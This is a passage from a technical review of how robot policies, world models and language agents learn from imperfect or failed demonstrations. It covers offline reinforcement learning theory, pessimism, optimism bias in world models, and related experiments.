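Later work closed most of the gap between what this method achieves and what is possible. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026), a textbook account, shows that about S·C·H³/ε² rows are enough to bring the loss below ε if the learner knows the rewards. When C is above 2, no method can do this with substantially fewer. The number of rows needed is proportional to C, so the learner may need ten times as many rows if the best policy supplied only a tenth of them as it would if that policy had supplied them all.

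Chen and colleagues point out that this can be far less data than it would take to estimate the whole environment. A learner can therefore find a nearly optimal policy without learning what most actions lead to. That is enough for someone who only wants the task done, but it makes good performance weak evidence that a model has learned what the alternatives lead to.

### Critical states

The limit on expert data describes the worst case, and many tasks leave more room for error. Kumar and colleagues call a state *non-critical* if many actions there are nearly as good as the best one (within ε/H) and the rest are clearly worse. For example, a robot in a wide tunnel can head in many directions and still get through. A narrow doorway is a critical state because the robot has to get the direction right.

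They prove that an offline method's loss is no larger than cloning's, up to a constant factor, if no policy spends more than about one step per episode (a share 1/H of its time) in critical states. In other states, rewards let the offline method quickly find any good-enough action, while cloning keeps fitting the expert's exact choice. In critical states, the two do equally well.

The proof also assumes that states appear in the data as often as the best policy visits them, and that every action appears in every state at least some minimum number of times. An expert who always walks forward doesn't produce such data, so the result applies to a learner that has already seen the alternatives. A learner can't tell the safe corridor from the dangerous one using forward steps alone.

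Offline learning gains an advantage where mistakes matter least. Kumar and colleagues cite cliff walking as a task that doesn't meet this condition, because a single wrong action in any state sends the walker over the edge.

### Noisy data on long tasks

Kumar and colleagues also compare an offline method trained on noisy data with cloning trained on the same amount of expert data. The noisy data must satisfy a coverage condition for some number b. If the best policy visits a state-action pair at least b times per episode on average, that pair must make up at least a share b of the data. They consider this reasonable when the expert sometimes acts at random. The total reward of an episode again can't exceed 1. Apart from logarithmic factors, the offline method's loss is then at most of order

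√(H/(b·N)) + H/(b·N) + √b + C·S/N

The paper concludes that if b is about √H/N, the loss grows as √H, compared with H for cloning. Noisy data would then be more valuable than an equal amount of perfect data on long tasks.

This result compares only how two guarantees grow with H and doesn't predict the loss on any particular task. With that choice of b, the second term equals √H however large N is, and a bound of √H is useless because the loss can't exceed 1.

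With a larger b, the bound shrinks as the data grows, but the task limits how large b can be. In the 100-step corridor, the best policy visits 100 pairs once each, so b can't exceed 0.01. With a million rows, the bound is then about 0.2, ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding figure for cloning expert data, S·H/N, is about 0.02, so the guarantee for expert data is better in this example. Kumar and colleagues' experiments, covered in the next section, are stronger evidence in favour of noisy data than this theorem.

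### Pessimism

Offline learning needs a way to handle actions it has little data on. Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours actions whose value the learner has overestimated. In an example from Chen and colleagues, one option has an average reward of 1 and the other 0, with random noise of standard deviation 1 on each reward. The dataset contains the better option N − 1 times and the worse one once. A learner that picks the option with the higher observed average chooses wrongly at least 7.5% of the time, no matter how large N is, because a single lucky reward can give the worse option the higher average.

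In a task with many steps, a learner that overestimates an action in one state also overestimates every earlier action that leads there. Rawat recounts experiments in which standard reinforcement learning methods, trained on a fixed log, did worse than the mediocre policy that had produced the log.

*Pessimism* corrects for this by subtracting a penalty from each estimate. The penalty shrinks as the number of records of that action grows. For the two options, Chen and colleagues use

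penalty = √(2·log(4A/δ) / n)

where A is the number of options, n is how often the data contains this one, and δ is the accepted probability of failure. With A = 2 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 3.2 for an option with one record and 0.1 for an option with 1,000. The worse option's single reward would have to be above about 4.1 to win, which almost never happens.

For tasks with many steps, Rashidinejad and colleagues' method estimates the values of later states before earlier ones and subtracts the penalty at each stage. An action then gets a low value if it has few records or leads to states where every action has few. An action with no records gets the lowest possible value.

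Practical methods do something similar. Rawat describes Conservative Q-Learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, and Batch-Constrained Q-Learning, which excludes actions that the logged policy was unlikely to take.

A pessimistic learner with the expert's data goes forward in both of the corridors described at the start of this section. It treats the step to the left as fatal, which is true in only one of them, but it acts well in both. Chen and colleagues mention an explicit version of pessimism, in which the learner considers all the models that fit the data and plans for the least favourable one, which here is the corridor with the drop.

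Pessimism can thus replace knowledge when the aim is to avoid a mistake and the data contains a good alternative. But the learner also avoids harmless actions and misses shortcuts. It clears the obstacle in both corridors, taking a penalty of 10 each time, though in the safe one it could have walked around the obstacle without penalty.

This substitution fails once the mistake has happened. The expert's data contains none of the three actions on the ledge of the original corridor, so a pessimistic learner gives all of them the same lowest value. Rashidinejad and colleagues write that their method has "absolutely no basis" for finding the right action in a state where the data never contains it. If the learner chooses at random, it is as likely to step left as right, and about half the time it will fall before getting back to the walkway.

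The theorems hold despite these gaps in the data because they concern average reward, and the best policy rarely enters the missing states. Their guarantees don't cover a walker that is pushed onto the ledge more often than the best policy would go there.

Pessimism can even prolong a mistake. Suppose the log contains many walks in which someone stepped onto the ledge at position 50 and carried on for three steps before stepping right, but none in which they stepped right immediately. A pessimistic learner on the ledge at position 50 will take the same three extra steps. Batch-Constrained Q-Learning has the same limitation. Rawat notes that it can't discover the best action in a state if the logged policy never took that action there, however large the dataset.

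## Do control policies do better when imperfect data is mixed in?

Imperfect data has improved control policies in many experiments, mostly where the learner had some way to tell good actions from bad. Without one, a policy copies the bad actions along with the good. The theorems allow for either gains or losses, so experiments are needed to measure their size.

### Noisy data against expert data

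Kumar and colleagues tested their theory on tasks ranging from small grids to video games. In one group of tasks, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer and grasp the object inside, after clearing away anything that blocked the drawer. It earned a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Each dataset held 5,000 recordings. The expert data came from a nearly perfect hand-written script, with its failures removed. The noisy data came from an error-prone version of the script and kept the failures. That version managed the drawers only 40–50% of the time and grasped the object about 70% of the time.

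| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline learning, expert data | Offline learning, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close another drawer first | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Move an object out of the way first | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The offline method here is Conservative Q-Learning. The first and last columns of results differ in both algorithm and data, while the middle column changes only the algorithm. Changing the algorithm adds 9 to 32 percentage points, and using the noisy data adds another 40 to 62.

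The table has no column for cloning the noisy data, but even a perfect copy of the noisy script would fail at the drawer about half the time, so imitation can't explain success rates around 90%. The rewards let the learner do better than the script that produced its data. They helped less with the expert data, probably because every recording ended in success, so none showed what leads to failure.

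The gridworlds were 10 squares by 10, with a goal, walls and lava. One move in ten went in a direction the player hadn't chosen. Cloning did best when the data came from the optimal policy and the starting positions were the same as in the test. When the optimal policy's data came from other starting positions, offline learning did much better than cloning. Its lead also grew as the researchers mixed in more data from random play.

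### Where cloning won

Cloning beat offline learning in several comparisons on expert data. When a simulated hand had to open a door, cloning scored 86.3% and offline learning 79.1%, though the margins of error overlap. In a large maze, cloning reached the goal 4.8% of the time, while offline learning never did. In a medium maze the two were about level, at 53.2% for cloning and 55.9% for offline learning. Recordings from varied starting positions raised offline learning to 67.0% in the medium maze, but cloning only to 55.2%. The expert in those recordings acted well throughout, so more varied data can be more useful even when it contains no bad actions.

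The results on seven Atari games were mixed too. The expert data was the last million steps of a game-playing program's training. For the noisy data, Kumar and colleagues replaced half of those steps with ones from early in training, when the program still played badly. Offline learning on the noisy data beat cloning on the expert data in five games, including Asterix, where it scored 158 to cloning's 41, and lost in Pong and Q*bert. Offline learning scored higher with the noisy data than with the expert data in four games and lower in three.

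These comparisons depend on careful tuning. Before tuning, offline learning reached the medium maze's goal only 20.8% of the time and was no better than cloning on two of the three drawer tasks.

### Filtering and stitching

A simpler way to use rewards is to clone only the episodes that earned the most. Kumar and colleagues note that this wastes data if it all comes from experts, but can work better than cloning everything if the data is mixed. This fits the earlier results in which removing poor recordings improved robot policies.

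Filtering out failed episodes also discards their good parts. Suppose one walker gets from the entrance to a junction and then falls, while another starts at the junction and reaches the exit. The filter keeps only the second walk. An offline method can find a complete route by joining the first walk, up to the junction, to the second. Researchers call this *stitching*. To do this, the method has to value the junction by the best continuation in the data instead of by what the first walker did next.

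Some methods use rewards without going that far. One of them estimates how well the policy that produced the data would do after each action, then shifts the cloned policy once towards the better actions. On the noisy Atari data, this method scored lower in all seven games than plain cloning did on the expert data, so having rewards was not enough to make the noisy data worth using. Kumar and colleagues used one setting for all the games, which may have lowered the method's scores.

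### Exploration without a task

An action can be a mistake in one task and useful in another. A simulated figure that tips over backwards has failed at walking, but the recording may help it learn to flip. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) introduces ExORL, a method based on this idea. A program explores for a million steps with no task, for example by seeking out situations that it predicts badly. The researchers then choose a task and calculate the reward for each recorded step. A learner trains on the recorded steps and their rewards, without any further trials.

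The learner nearly mastered standing and walking from a single log of a walking figure, and made some progress on running. An exploration log gave 106% better performance, averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping, than a log from a program that had practised only standing. The standing log worked well only for standing.

TD3 usually learned best. It is an ordinary reinforcement learning method with no safeguard against relying on guesses about actions missing from a fixed dataset, yet it did better than Conservative Q-Learning and two other methods designed for such datasets. Yarats and colleagues suggest that with varied data, the learner has to guess less about untried actions. If so, pessimism about those actions is useful mainly when the data is narrow.

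Variety didn't always help. On a task where a simulated cheetah had to run, the learner fell well short of the best policy, probably because the log contained too little fast running. For a robot arm that had to reach a target, random movements gave better data than any of the exploration programs, which drove the arm out of the task area. ExORL also needs a reward that can be calculated for any recorded step, and a place where a machine can safely try anything.

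### Actions that lead back to the expert's path

Many real logs contain no rewards. A car company might have a few recordings of expert drivers and many of ordinary ones. One approach is to keep only the ordinary drivers' actions that resemble the experts'. Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, point out that this discards examples of drivers recovering from mistakes. The experts never drifted onto the verge, so a recording of an ordinary driver steering back from it doesn't resemble theirs.

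Yue and colleagues train a classifier to recognise states that look like the expert's, then keep the actions in the imperfect recordings that lead to such states. Their policy clones the expert data together with these actions, which are weighted to limit interference. If a clumsy walker in the corridor had stepped onto the ledge and back, this method would keep the step back because it ends on the walkway, whereas a filter based on similarity would drop it.

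The method did best on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically by a factor of two to five. A theoretical argument also supports it for worlds without randomness where the learner may start in an unfamiliar place. If the imperfect data shows enough ways back to familiar places and the expert does about equally well from every start, the number of expert demonstrations needed no longer has to grow with the task's length. For a loss of at most 1 on a 1,000-step task, the bound falls from the order of 1,000 demonstrations per state to the order of one.

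The method assumes only that returning to a familiar state is better than acting at random. It can't choose a route back that nobody recorded, and it has no information about the downsides of each route.

### Quality labels for large robot policies

The newest robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers train them mostly by imitation, on data of very uneven quality.

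Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe such a model from the company Physical Intelligence. They ranked recordings of people folding laundry with remote-controlled robots by speed and fold quality. They then made four datasets, from the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of the recordings, and trained two models on each, one with labels and one without. The labels gave the length of the episode, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake in a given stretch of the recording.

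With labels, performance kept improving up to the full dataset, even though average quality was falling, whereas without labels, adding the poorer recordings could make performance worse. The model can use a poor recording because it learns what folding looks like at each level of quality. When the robot is put to work, its prompt always specifies quality 5, a fast time and no mistakes.

The experiment shows that the same poor recordings can help or hurt a model, depending on whether it has labels for them. It doesn't show that a poor recording is as useful as a good one, because the larger datasets differed in both size and quality. The full model also learned from runs by earlier models, including failures. It did worse at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry when the researchers left out either those runs or the labels.

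A model can supply some of the labels. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto et al., 2025) trains a second model to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. The policy then trains on actions marked "good" if they bring success closer than expected and "bad" otherwise. The data includes demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections from people who took over. On some of the hardest tasks, the robot completed more than twice as many runs per hour and failed about half as often. These gains come from practice and labels together. Like the method that did badly on the noisy Atari data, this one estimates how well the policies that produced the data would do, but it can repeat the process with fresh attempts.

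Some projects use extra data to save human effort. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) compares 40 human demonstrations per task with a mix of 20 human and 20 machine-generated ones. Each version succeeded in 41 of 80 trials, so generated demonstrations could replace half of the human ones without lowering the overall score. Without a test of 20 human demonstrations alone, we can't tell how much the generated ones contributed.

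### Failures as something to steer away from

A policy can also learn from failures by modelling them separately. Zheng, Marri and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Forward*, give a robot policy two action generators, one trained on successes and one on failures. Both start from random noise and refine it over several steps into a movement. At each step, the robot uses

guided prediction = success prediction − λ · failure prediction

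where λ = α(1 − cos θ), θ is the angle between the two predictions, and α sets the overall strength. When the robot first reaches for an object, successful and failed attempts look much alike, so θ is small and the failure generator has almost no influence. Its influence grows as the two predictions diverge. Too much of it does harm: on a cube-stacking task, raising α from 1 to 5 lowered success from 84.7% to 76.0%.

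The training data for five simulated tasks consisted of 1,500 successes, 1,000 corrected failures and 1,500 raw failures. The corrected failures are recovery examples, in which a planning program took over and finished the task. On a task of putting a bowl on a plate and a spoon in the bowl, the policy succeeded 38.6% of the time with successes alone. Adding recovery examples raised this to 45.3%, adding failure guidance raised it to 50.7%, and adding both raised it to 56.7%. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that knowing how to recover and knowing what to avoid help in different ways. Part of the gain from recovery examples may come from having more data.

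A test on a real robot avoided that problem by using one trained model with the guidance on and off. The model had learned from 50 successful or corrected recordings and 50 failures. It picked up a cube in 25 of 50 trials without the guidance and in 46 with it.

*Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) also separates the two uses of data. Failed demonstrations help train a planner that scores how feasible each option is, while a separate part of the system carries out the movements.

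### When labelled failures hurt

In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result by labelling the data. Their tasks contain hidden traps, such as a lock that only turns anticlockwise or a card too thin to pick up from above. They trained two robot policies on both successful and failed episodes, adding "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure" to each instruction. During testing, they always asked for success.

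The policies trained with imperfect data mixed in did worse than ones trained on successes alone for the same number of steps. Given three attempts at each of 31 new task set-ups, one policy solved 2 instead of 7, and the other solved 1 instead of 6. These counts are small, but both policies also solved fewer of the set-ups they had trained on.

Xie and colleagues point out that with a fixed amount of training, each failure included takes the place of a success, and that their test doesn't isolate the cause. The labels may also have been too coarse. A failed episode can contain many sensible steps, as the earlier study of coding agents found, but here every step in it was labelled "failure". The quality labels in π0.7, by contrast, also mark the particular stretches where a mistake happened.

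After a mistake, robots often keep retrying the same thing, and *WorldGuide* (2026) reports that these long loops can also interfere with training. Its developers therefore end each failed recording two short sequences of actions after the failure begins.

Failures are also of little use to a policy that almost never succeeds. In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), a robot learns a plugging-in task from the contrast between its own successful and failed attempts. With initial training on 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations, it succeeded 70.0% of the time in unfamiliar conditions. Without that training, it almost never succeeded, because its attempts were too aimless to provide a contrast to learn from.

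### What the learner needs

To benefit from imperfect data, a learner needs something that separates the good actions from the bad, such as a reward, a label, or a set of trusted demonstrations to compare with. This signal also has to be detailed enough for the task. The mixing ratio alone doesn't determine whether imperfect data helps. Raw failures helped in both Zheng and colleagues' simulations, where they made up three-eighths of the recordings, and their real-robot test, where they made up half.

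Suppose that in some recordings of the corridor, the walker steps onto the ledge, steps back and carries on. Plain cloning copies both steps. If each of these recordings is labelled "mistake" and the policy is asked for walks without one, it learns to stay off the ledge, but the only examples of stepping back are in recordings labelled "mistake". Labelling individual steps would let it learn to step back while still avoiding the ledge, as would selecting actions that return to the expert's path, which needs no labels. If an obstacle blocks the walkway and clearing it carries a penalty of 10, the policy also needs the penalties to work out that a short detour along the ledge carries a smaller one.

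## Do world models trained on successes predict failure?

World models trained mostly on successes often predict success for actions that fail. The error is worst when a grip fails and mildest when the robot visibly misses its target. Training on a few hundred verified failures can correct much of this error, but it has made the robots only slightly better at their tasks, if at all.

These errors matter most when a *planner* relies on the model. A planner is a program that tries many courses of action in the model and picks the one with the best predicted outcome. In the dangerous version of the corridor, an obstacle blocks the walkway. The expert's recordings contain only forward steps, so a model can fit them perfectly by predicting that the walker moves one position forward whatever action it takes. That model predicts that a step to the left gets past the obstacle without penalty, so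 the planner would choose that step and send the walker over the edge.

### Which data a planner needs

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked what data would prevent this. They assume that the learner knows the costs and only has to learn where actions lead. Let ε be the model's average prediction error on its training data. Let C₁ be the concentrability coefficient of the planner's policy with respect to that data, and C₂ the coefficient of a policy we would like to match, such as the expert's. If the planner finds the best policy according to the model, then

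J(planner) ≤ J(other policy) + ½ · (C₁ + C₂) · K · ε

where K grows with the square of the horizon. In some tasks the two sides are equal.

As before, the expert's own recordings make C₂ equal to 1 for the expert but can leave C₁ infinite. Evenly spread data keeps C₁ finite but makes the coefficients larger. Nobody knows in advance where the planner's policy will go, but it tends to go where the model underestimates the cost.

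Ross and Bagnell's solution applies DAgger to models. In each round, the planner works out a policy using the current model and runs it in the real world. Half of the new data comes from these runs and half from a fixed source of good exploration, such as the expert. The learner then fits a new model to everything collected so far. Since the planner's own runs supply half of each round's data, errors in the states it visits now count towards ε, and C₁ drops out of the bound:

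J(best policy found) ≤ J(other policy) + C₂ · K · ε

The method can still fail if no available model fits all the data, but the training error will then be high, whereas a model fitted once to a fixed dataset can lead to bad plans even when its training error is low. As with DAgger, the learner has to make a mistake before it can learn from it. In the blocked corridor, the first plan would end in a fall, the log would record it, and the second model would include the drop.

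In tests on a simulated helicopter, the iterative method beat a model fitted once, with all three exploration sources tested. An older method, which used the expert's recordings only in the first round and the learner's own flights after that, improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attributed this to the lack of further expert data. The planner's own attempts correct the model where it is too optimistic, but the model also needs continuing data from the states a good policy visits.

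### Optimism bias

Given a camera image and a sequence of actions, many of today's robot world models generate the video frames that should follow. In an example from *WorldGuide*, a robot closes its gripper slightly to one side of an object and then lifts. The movement looks much like a successful grasp, but the object stays on the table. A model trained mostly on successful demonstrations may still predict that the object will rise with the gripper.

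Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, call this *optimism bias* and define it as the share of failing actions for which the model shows the task succeeding. They take a successful sequence of actions and alter it in one of six ways: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, an unsteady contact, a tilted wrist or an overshoot. The model generates one video for the original actions and one for the altered ones, starting from the same image. Models that take text instead of motor commands get the mistake as a written instruction. An AI judge looks at seven late frames and decides by majority vote whether the model has shown the failure.

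The best of the 12 model configurations showed the failure in 87.2% of cases, and the worst two showed it in 12.8%. Larger models were not reliably better. The 2-billion-parameter version of the DreamDojo model scored 48.7%, while the 14-billion-parameter version was one of the two that scored 12.8%.

Further training on successful recordings of a humanoid robot raised the share of normal tasks that the smaller version of DreamDojo completed in its videos from 14% to 92%, but lowered its score for showing failures from 48.7% to 23.1%. This drop may overstate the damage, because a model that rarely completes any task will get some failures right by accident. The larger version scored 12.8% for showing failures both before and after the training.

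Yang and colleagues rely on basic physics to decide which altered actions should fail, but some of those actions might succeed. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, and 1,196 of 1,680 attempts still succeeded, including more than half of those at the strongest setting. The robots and tasks were different, so the share of altered actions that would succeed in MiraBench may be much lower, but some of the predictions it counts as optimistic could be correct.

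### Altering demonstrations and executing them

Xu and colleagues use these altered demonstrations to repair existing world models, a method they call CureWM. They divide a successful demonstration into approaching, grasping, carrying and placing, then alter the actions by several different amounts from a chosen moment onwards. They execute each new sequence from the same starting point and record whether the task succeeds. They add both the successes and the failures to the training data, without changing the model's design or training objective.

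Most of the tests use Cosmos Policy, which predicts video, the robot's next actions and a *value*, which scores how likely and how near success is. In training, failed attempts get a value of 0, and successful ones get a higher value the closer they are to finishing. The tasks come from LIBERO, a benchmark with four groups of simulated robot-arm tasks. For one group, LIBERO-Goal, the researchers added 242 failures and 580 successes to the 2,000 recordings in the official training data.

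They then tested the model on 484 other failures from LIBERO-Goal, counting a prediction as optimistic if the value was above 0.5. About 80% of the released model's predictions were optimistic, and further training on the official data didn't change that. Training with the altered demonstrations lowered the share to 30%, and three more training runs gave results between 38% and 43%.

The official data included 300 failed attempts by a robot policy, but showing these to the model more often still left optimism at 78%. Xu and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the argument about the two corridors. If a dataset contains only one action for each situation, a model can ignore the action and fit the outcomes just as well, by learning only which situations end in success.

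A model can't fit the data well while ignoring the action if the data includes a success and a failure that start from the same situation. A model that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. The best choice is ½, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, on each recording. A model that uses the action can bring the loss close to zero. This argument is about what the data allows, and a real network may also learn about an action from similar situations.

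The model may also have memorised that the demonstrations in the official training data end well. Most of the 484 test failures started from those demonstrations, and optimism on them before the repair works out at about 86%, compared with 28% on the 53 failures that started from unfamiliar demonstrations. However, those 53 come from only three demonstrations, which is too few to be sure.

### Optimism and discrimination

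A model that predicts failure for every action has no optimism, but it is useless for choosing between actions. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure *discrimination*, how well the model tells successful actions from failing ones. One measure is the gap between the average values of successful and failing actions. Another is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

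On LIBERO-Goal, the repair raised the gap from 0.003 to 0.282 and the AUROC from 0.495 to 0.743. The gap widened because the average value of the failures fell from 0.602 to 0.300, while that of the successes fell only from 0.605 to 0.582.

On LIBERO-10, a group of longer tasks, optimism was 2.5% both before and after the repair. But the repaired model also gave 99% of the successes a value of 0.5 or less, and its AUROC was 0.493. The scoring may partly explain the low values, because each step remaining before success lowers the correct value by 1%. Even a perfect model would score a success below 0.5 if it were more than about 70 steps away.

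Wrong labels can also make a model look less optimistic than it should. In one test, the researchers labelled every altered demonstration a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures used in training, optimism was 10.3%, compared with 16.9% with correct labels. But the model gave the successes an average value of only 0.147, and its optimism on held-out failures was 57.9%, nearly twice as high as with correct labels. Executing the altered actions to label them correctly was therefore worthwhile.

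### Policy failures and altered demonstrations

Failures that a robot's policy makes on its own would be a more natural source of data. Xu and colleagues ran a policy 8,000 times on the LIBERO-Goal tasks and collected 238 failures. They then compared training on 140 of these with training on 140 failures from altered demonstrations, matching the number per task. Both training sets also included the official data and the 580 successful altered demonstrations, and training ran for the same number of steps.

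| Training data | Optimism | Average value of failures | Average value of successes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With fresh policy failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With failures from altered demonstrations | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy failures lowered the values of both successes and failures, so the gap between them barely grew. The altered demonstrations mainly lowered the values of failures. But they had an advantage in this test because the held-out failures came from the same six kinds of alteration. The altered demonstrations also share their opening actions with a success, while none of the policy failures matched a success exactly in this way. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered.

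What the model learned from altered demonstrations carried over unevenly to other mistakes. When the researchers left weak-grip or early-release failures out of the training data, the model still became less optimistic about them. When they left out tilted-wrist failures, it became slightly less optimistic about them in one test group and more so in the other.

The method also worked on a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. The researchers used Ctrl-World, a video model, and counted a prediction as optimistic if its last frames looked more like a recorded success than a recorded failure. After training on successes alone, 27 of 30 predictions were optimistic, compared with 10 of 30 with the altered demonstrations. Human raters also found the bias, but the image measure exaggerated it. For a model adapted only on successes, the raters judged that 8 of 15 failures had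 been shown as successes, compared with 13 by the image measure. With the altered demonstrations, the raters found none, compared with 6 by the image measure.

### What the repair costs

On LIBERO-Goal, the share of successes that the model wrongly scored as failures rose from 31% to 38%. Most of the increase came from demonstrations with a tilted wrist, where the share rose from 35% to 68%. The model had apparently learned to associate a tilted wrist with failure.

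Better predictions did not make the robot better at its tasks. Across the four LIBERO groups, its average success rate was 96.6% with the repair and 96.8% after the same amount of training on the official data. In tests on RoboCasa, a simulator of household tasks, using the model's values to pick the best of several candidate actions also did not produce a statistically significant gain.

Some RoboCasa results were clearly worse after training that included failed grasps. At 5,000 steps, success at opening a drawer fell from 28 out of 30 to 17, and at closing a double door from 30 to 23. Most of this drop disappeared with longer training. One likely cause is that Cosmos Policy also learns to predict the robot's actions, so it was learning to imitate the failed ones. When the researchers excluded failed actions from that part of the loss, success at 5,000 steps rose to 20 for the drawer and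 30 for the door. The same approach had worked for coding agents. On LIBERO, excluding failed actions hardly weakened the repair. The gap was 0.258 with the exclusion and 0.282 without it.

### Failures from a model fine-tuned on successes

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to contradict these findings. The researchers fine-tuned their world model, Prophet, on successful demonstrations from BRIDGE, a collection of real robot recordings. It still produced realistic videos of failure, in which the arm stopped short of its target or drifted away after touching it. The researchers show examples but don't measure how often this happens, so we don't know how reliably a model fine-tuned only on successes can show failure.

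Some indirect evidence suggests that the failures Prophet simulates are informative. The team let robot policies practise inside the model, while a separate AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded. The training method scores attempts relative to one another, so the policies would have learned nothing if every attempt had succeeded. But after practising in a version of Prophet adapted to the team's own robot arm, three policies improved their success rates on the real arm by 25 to 30 percentage points.

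Prophet's demonstrators sometimes adjusted an object's position partway through a recording, and the model's videos sometimes contain similar adjustments. Zhang, Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has learned faithfully from the recordings. But if the robot's actions don't cause the object to move, a policy practising in the model gets help that it won't have in reality.

### Does broader pretraining explain the difference?

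Before fine-tuning on BRIDGE, Prophet had trained on more than 31 million sampled trajectories from many robots and tasks. In such a large mixture, similar situations occur with different actions. In one recording the gripper closes on a cup, and in another it passes the cup on its way to a spoon. A model that ignored the action would fit this data badly, even if every recording showed a success at its own task. Pretraining helped Prophet follow actions more closely, reducing the error in predicted movement by about 15% on the team's own recordings.

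Broad pretraining isn't enough by itself, though. The Ctrl-World model that Xu and colleagues used on the real arm had trained on DROID, a large and varied robot dataset that is also one of Prophet's sources, but it was still optimistic after adaptation to successful demonstrations. None of these studies measured how often the same model shows failures with and without broad pretraining, so the effect of pretraining remains unknown.

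The kind of failure may explain more. In the BRIDGE examples, Prophet's arm ends up in the wrong place, and a model can get this right by drawing the arm where the actions put it. Whether a cup slips out of a weak grip depends on forces that hardly show in an image. Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Before the repair, the AUROC was 0.88 for overshooting, but only 0.45 for a weak grip and 0.41 for a tilted wrist. The repair raised the AUROC to 0.86 for a weak grip and 0.72 for a tilted wrist, and left it almost unchanged for overshooting. The overshooting figure rests on only 33 failures, but if the pattern holds, a model may be able to learn where the arm will go from successful demonstrations alone, but need examples of contact failures to predict them.

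### Using a world model to train a policy

A world model can improve a policy even if it predicts failure poorly, as long as the policy stays where the model is accurate. Park and Yang (2022), in *Model-based Offline Imitation Learning with Non-expert Data*, write that models learned from expert demonstrations alone are almost always too inaccurate to rely on. They therefore trained theirs on a million steps of poor behaviour as well as a few expert demonstrations. A policy then trains in the model. It copies the expert's actions where they are available, and elsewhere is rewarded for reaching states that a classifier can't distinguish from the expert's. The method is again pessimistic, because a penalty keeps the policy away from states where the model's predictions are uncertain.

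With a single expert demonstration, cloning reached 15% of the expert's score on a simulated hopping robot, while the model-based policy reached 83%. With 30 demonstrations, both were above 90%. The poor behaviour in this test came from a policy that was slowly learning the task. When it came from random movements, which covered fewer situations, the model-based policy still beat cloning in 8 of 12 comparisons. With three demonstrations, the model-based hopping policy reached 78% of the expert's score when its practice runs started from states in the poor-behaviour data, where the model was most accurate, but 36% when they started from the expert's states.

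*WorldGuide* measures how much failures add to a world model's usefulness. The world model is used only during training, to penalise a policy for actions whose predicted outcome differs from a success. A model pretrained on successes alone raised success rates by 0.8 to 2.8 percentage points across three simulated benchmarks. Adding failures from noisy controls, scripted errors and half-trained policies to the pretraining data raised them by another 0.3 to 1.6 points.

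A further training stage added 0.6 to 2.7 points. It pairs each successful stretch of a recording with the most similar-looking failure of the same task, taken from around the moment things went wrong, and trains the model to keep its predictions for the two apart. As in Xu and colleagues' experiments, close comparisons between success and failure helped more than just including failures in the data.

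How the policy's reward is calculated from the model also matters. A reward based on how closely the predicted outcome resembled the goal distinguished successes from failures no better than chance, even when the model had trained on failures. A simple classifier using that failure-trained model's predictions separated them with an AUROC of 0.81 for whole episodes, so the model contained information that the reward didn't use. A reward based on the matched pairs reached 0.85.

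In three real-robot tasks that left little room for error, the full method succeeded in 11 of 60 trials, compared with 7 for each of two other policies trained on the same demonstrations. All three policies still tended to get stuck retrying after a mistake, so training with a model that could recognise failure had not taught the policy to recover from it.

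## What do language agents gain from seeing the results of their own wrong actions?

Language agents complete more tasks after training that shows them the results of actions the expert didn't take. The gain is large on a few tasks and modest on most. It is less clear whether the agents improve because they learn what those results are, since in one experiment, training on incorrect results produced most of a similar gain.

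A single language model can be both the policy and the world model. States and actions are both text, so the network that writes the next action can also predict its result. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) applies this kind of prediction to seven types of environment, including web pages, phone apps and command lines.

### Trying the other actions

*Agent Learning via Early Experience*, by Zhang and colleagues, starts from ordinary demonstrations. At each state sᵢ where the expert took action aᵢ, the agent also tries K other actions. It records each alternative aᵢʲ and the state sᵢʲ that followed, with no score for the result.

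The researchers use this record in two ways. In *implicit world modelling*, the model learns to predict the next state, with the loss

L = − Σ log p(sᵢʲ | sᵢ, aᵢʲ)

This training also includes the expert's transitions. The same network then learns to copy the expert's actions in the usual way. It makes no explicit predictions when deployed, unlike an agent described in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026), which drafts an action, reads a prediction of the result and then revises the draft.

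In *self-reflection*, the model reads the expert's action, some alternatives and the outcome of each, and writes an explanation cᵢʲ of why the expert's action was better. The agent then trains to produce the explanation and the expert's action from the state alone:

L = − Σ log p(cᵢʲ, aᵢ | sᵢ)

The researchers mix these examples with the original demonstrations. Under both losses, the model can learn from a wrong action without learning to imitate it, because the action is either part of the input or argued against in the explanation.

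### A pair of blue headphones

In one example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, a customer wants blue wireless Bluetooth headphones for under $130. The agent has opened a page for children's headphones at $24.99. The colour options include "blue with ears" and "non-ears blue", and the expert clicks "non-ears blue".

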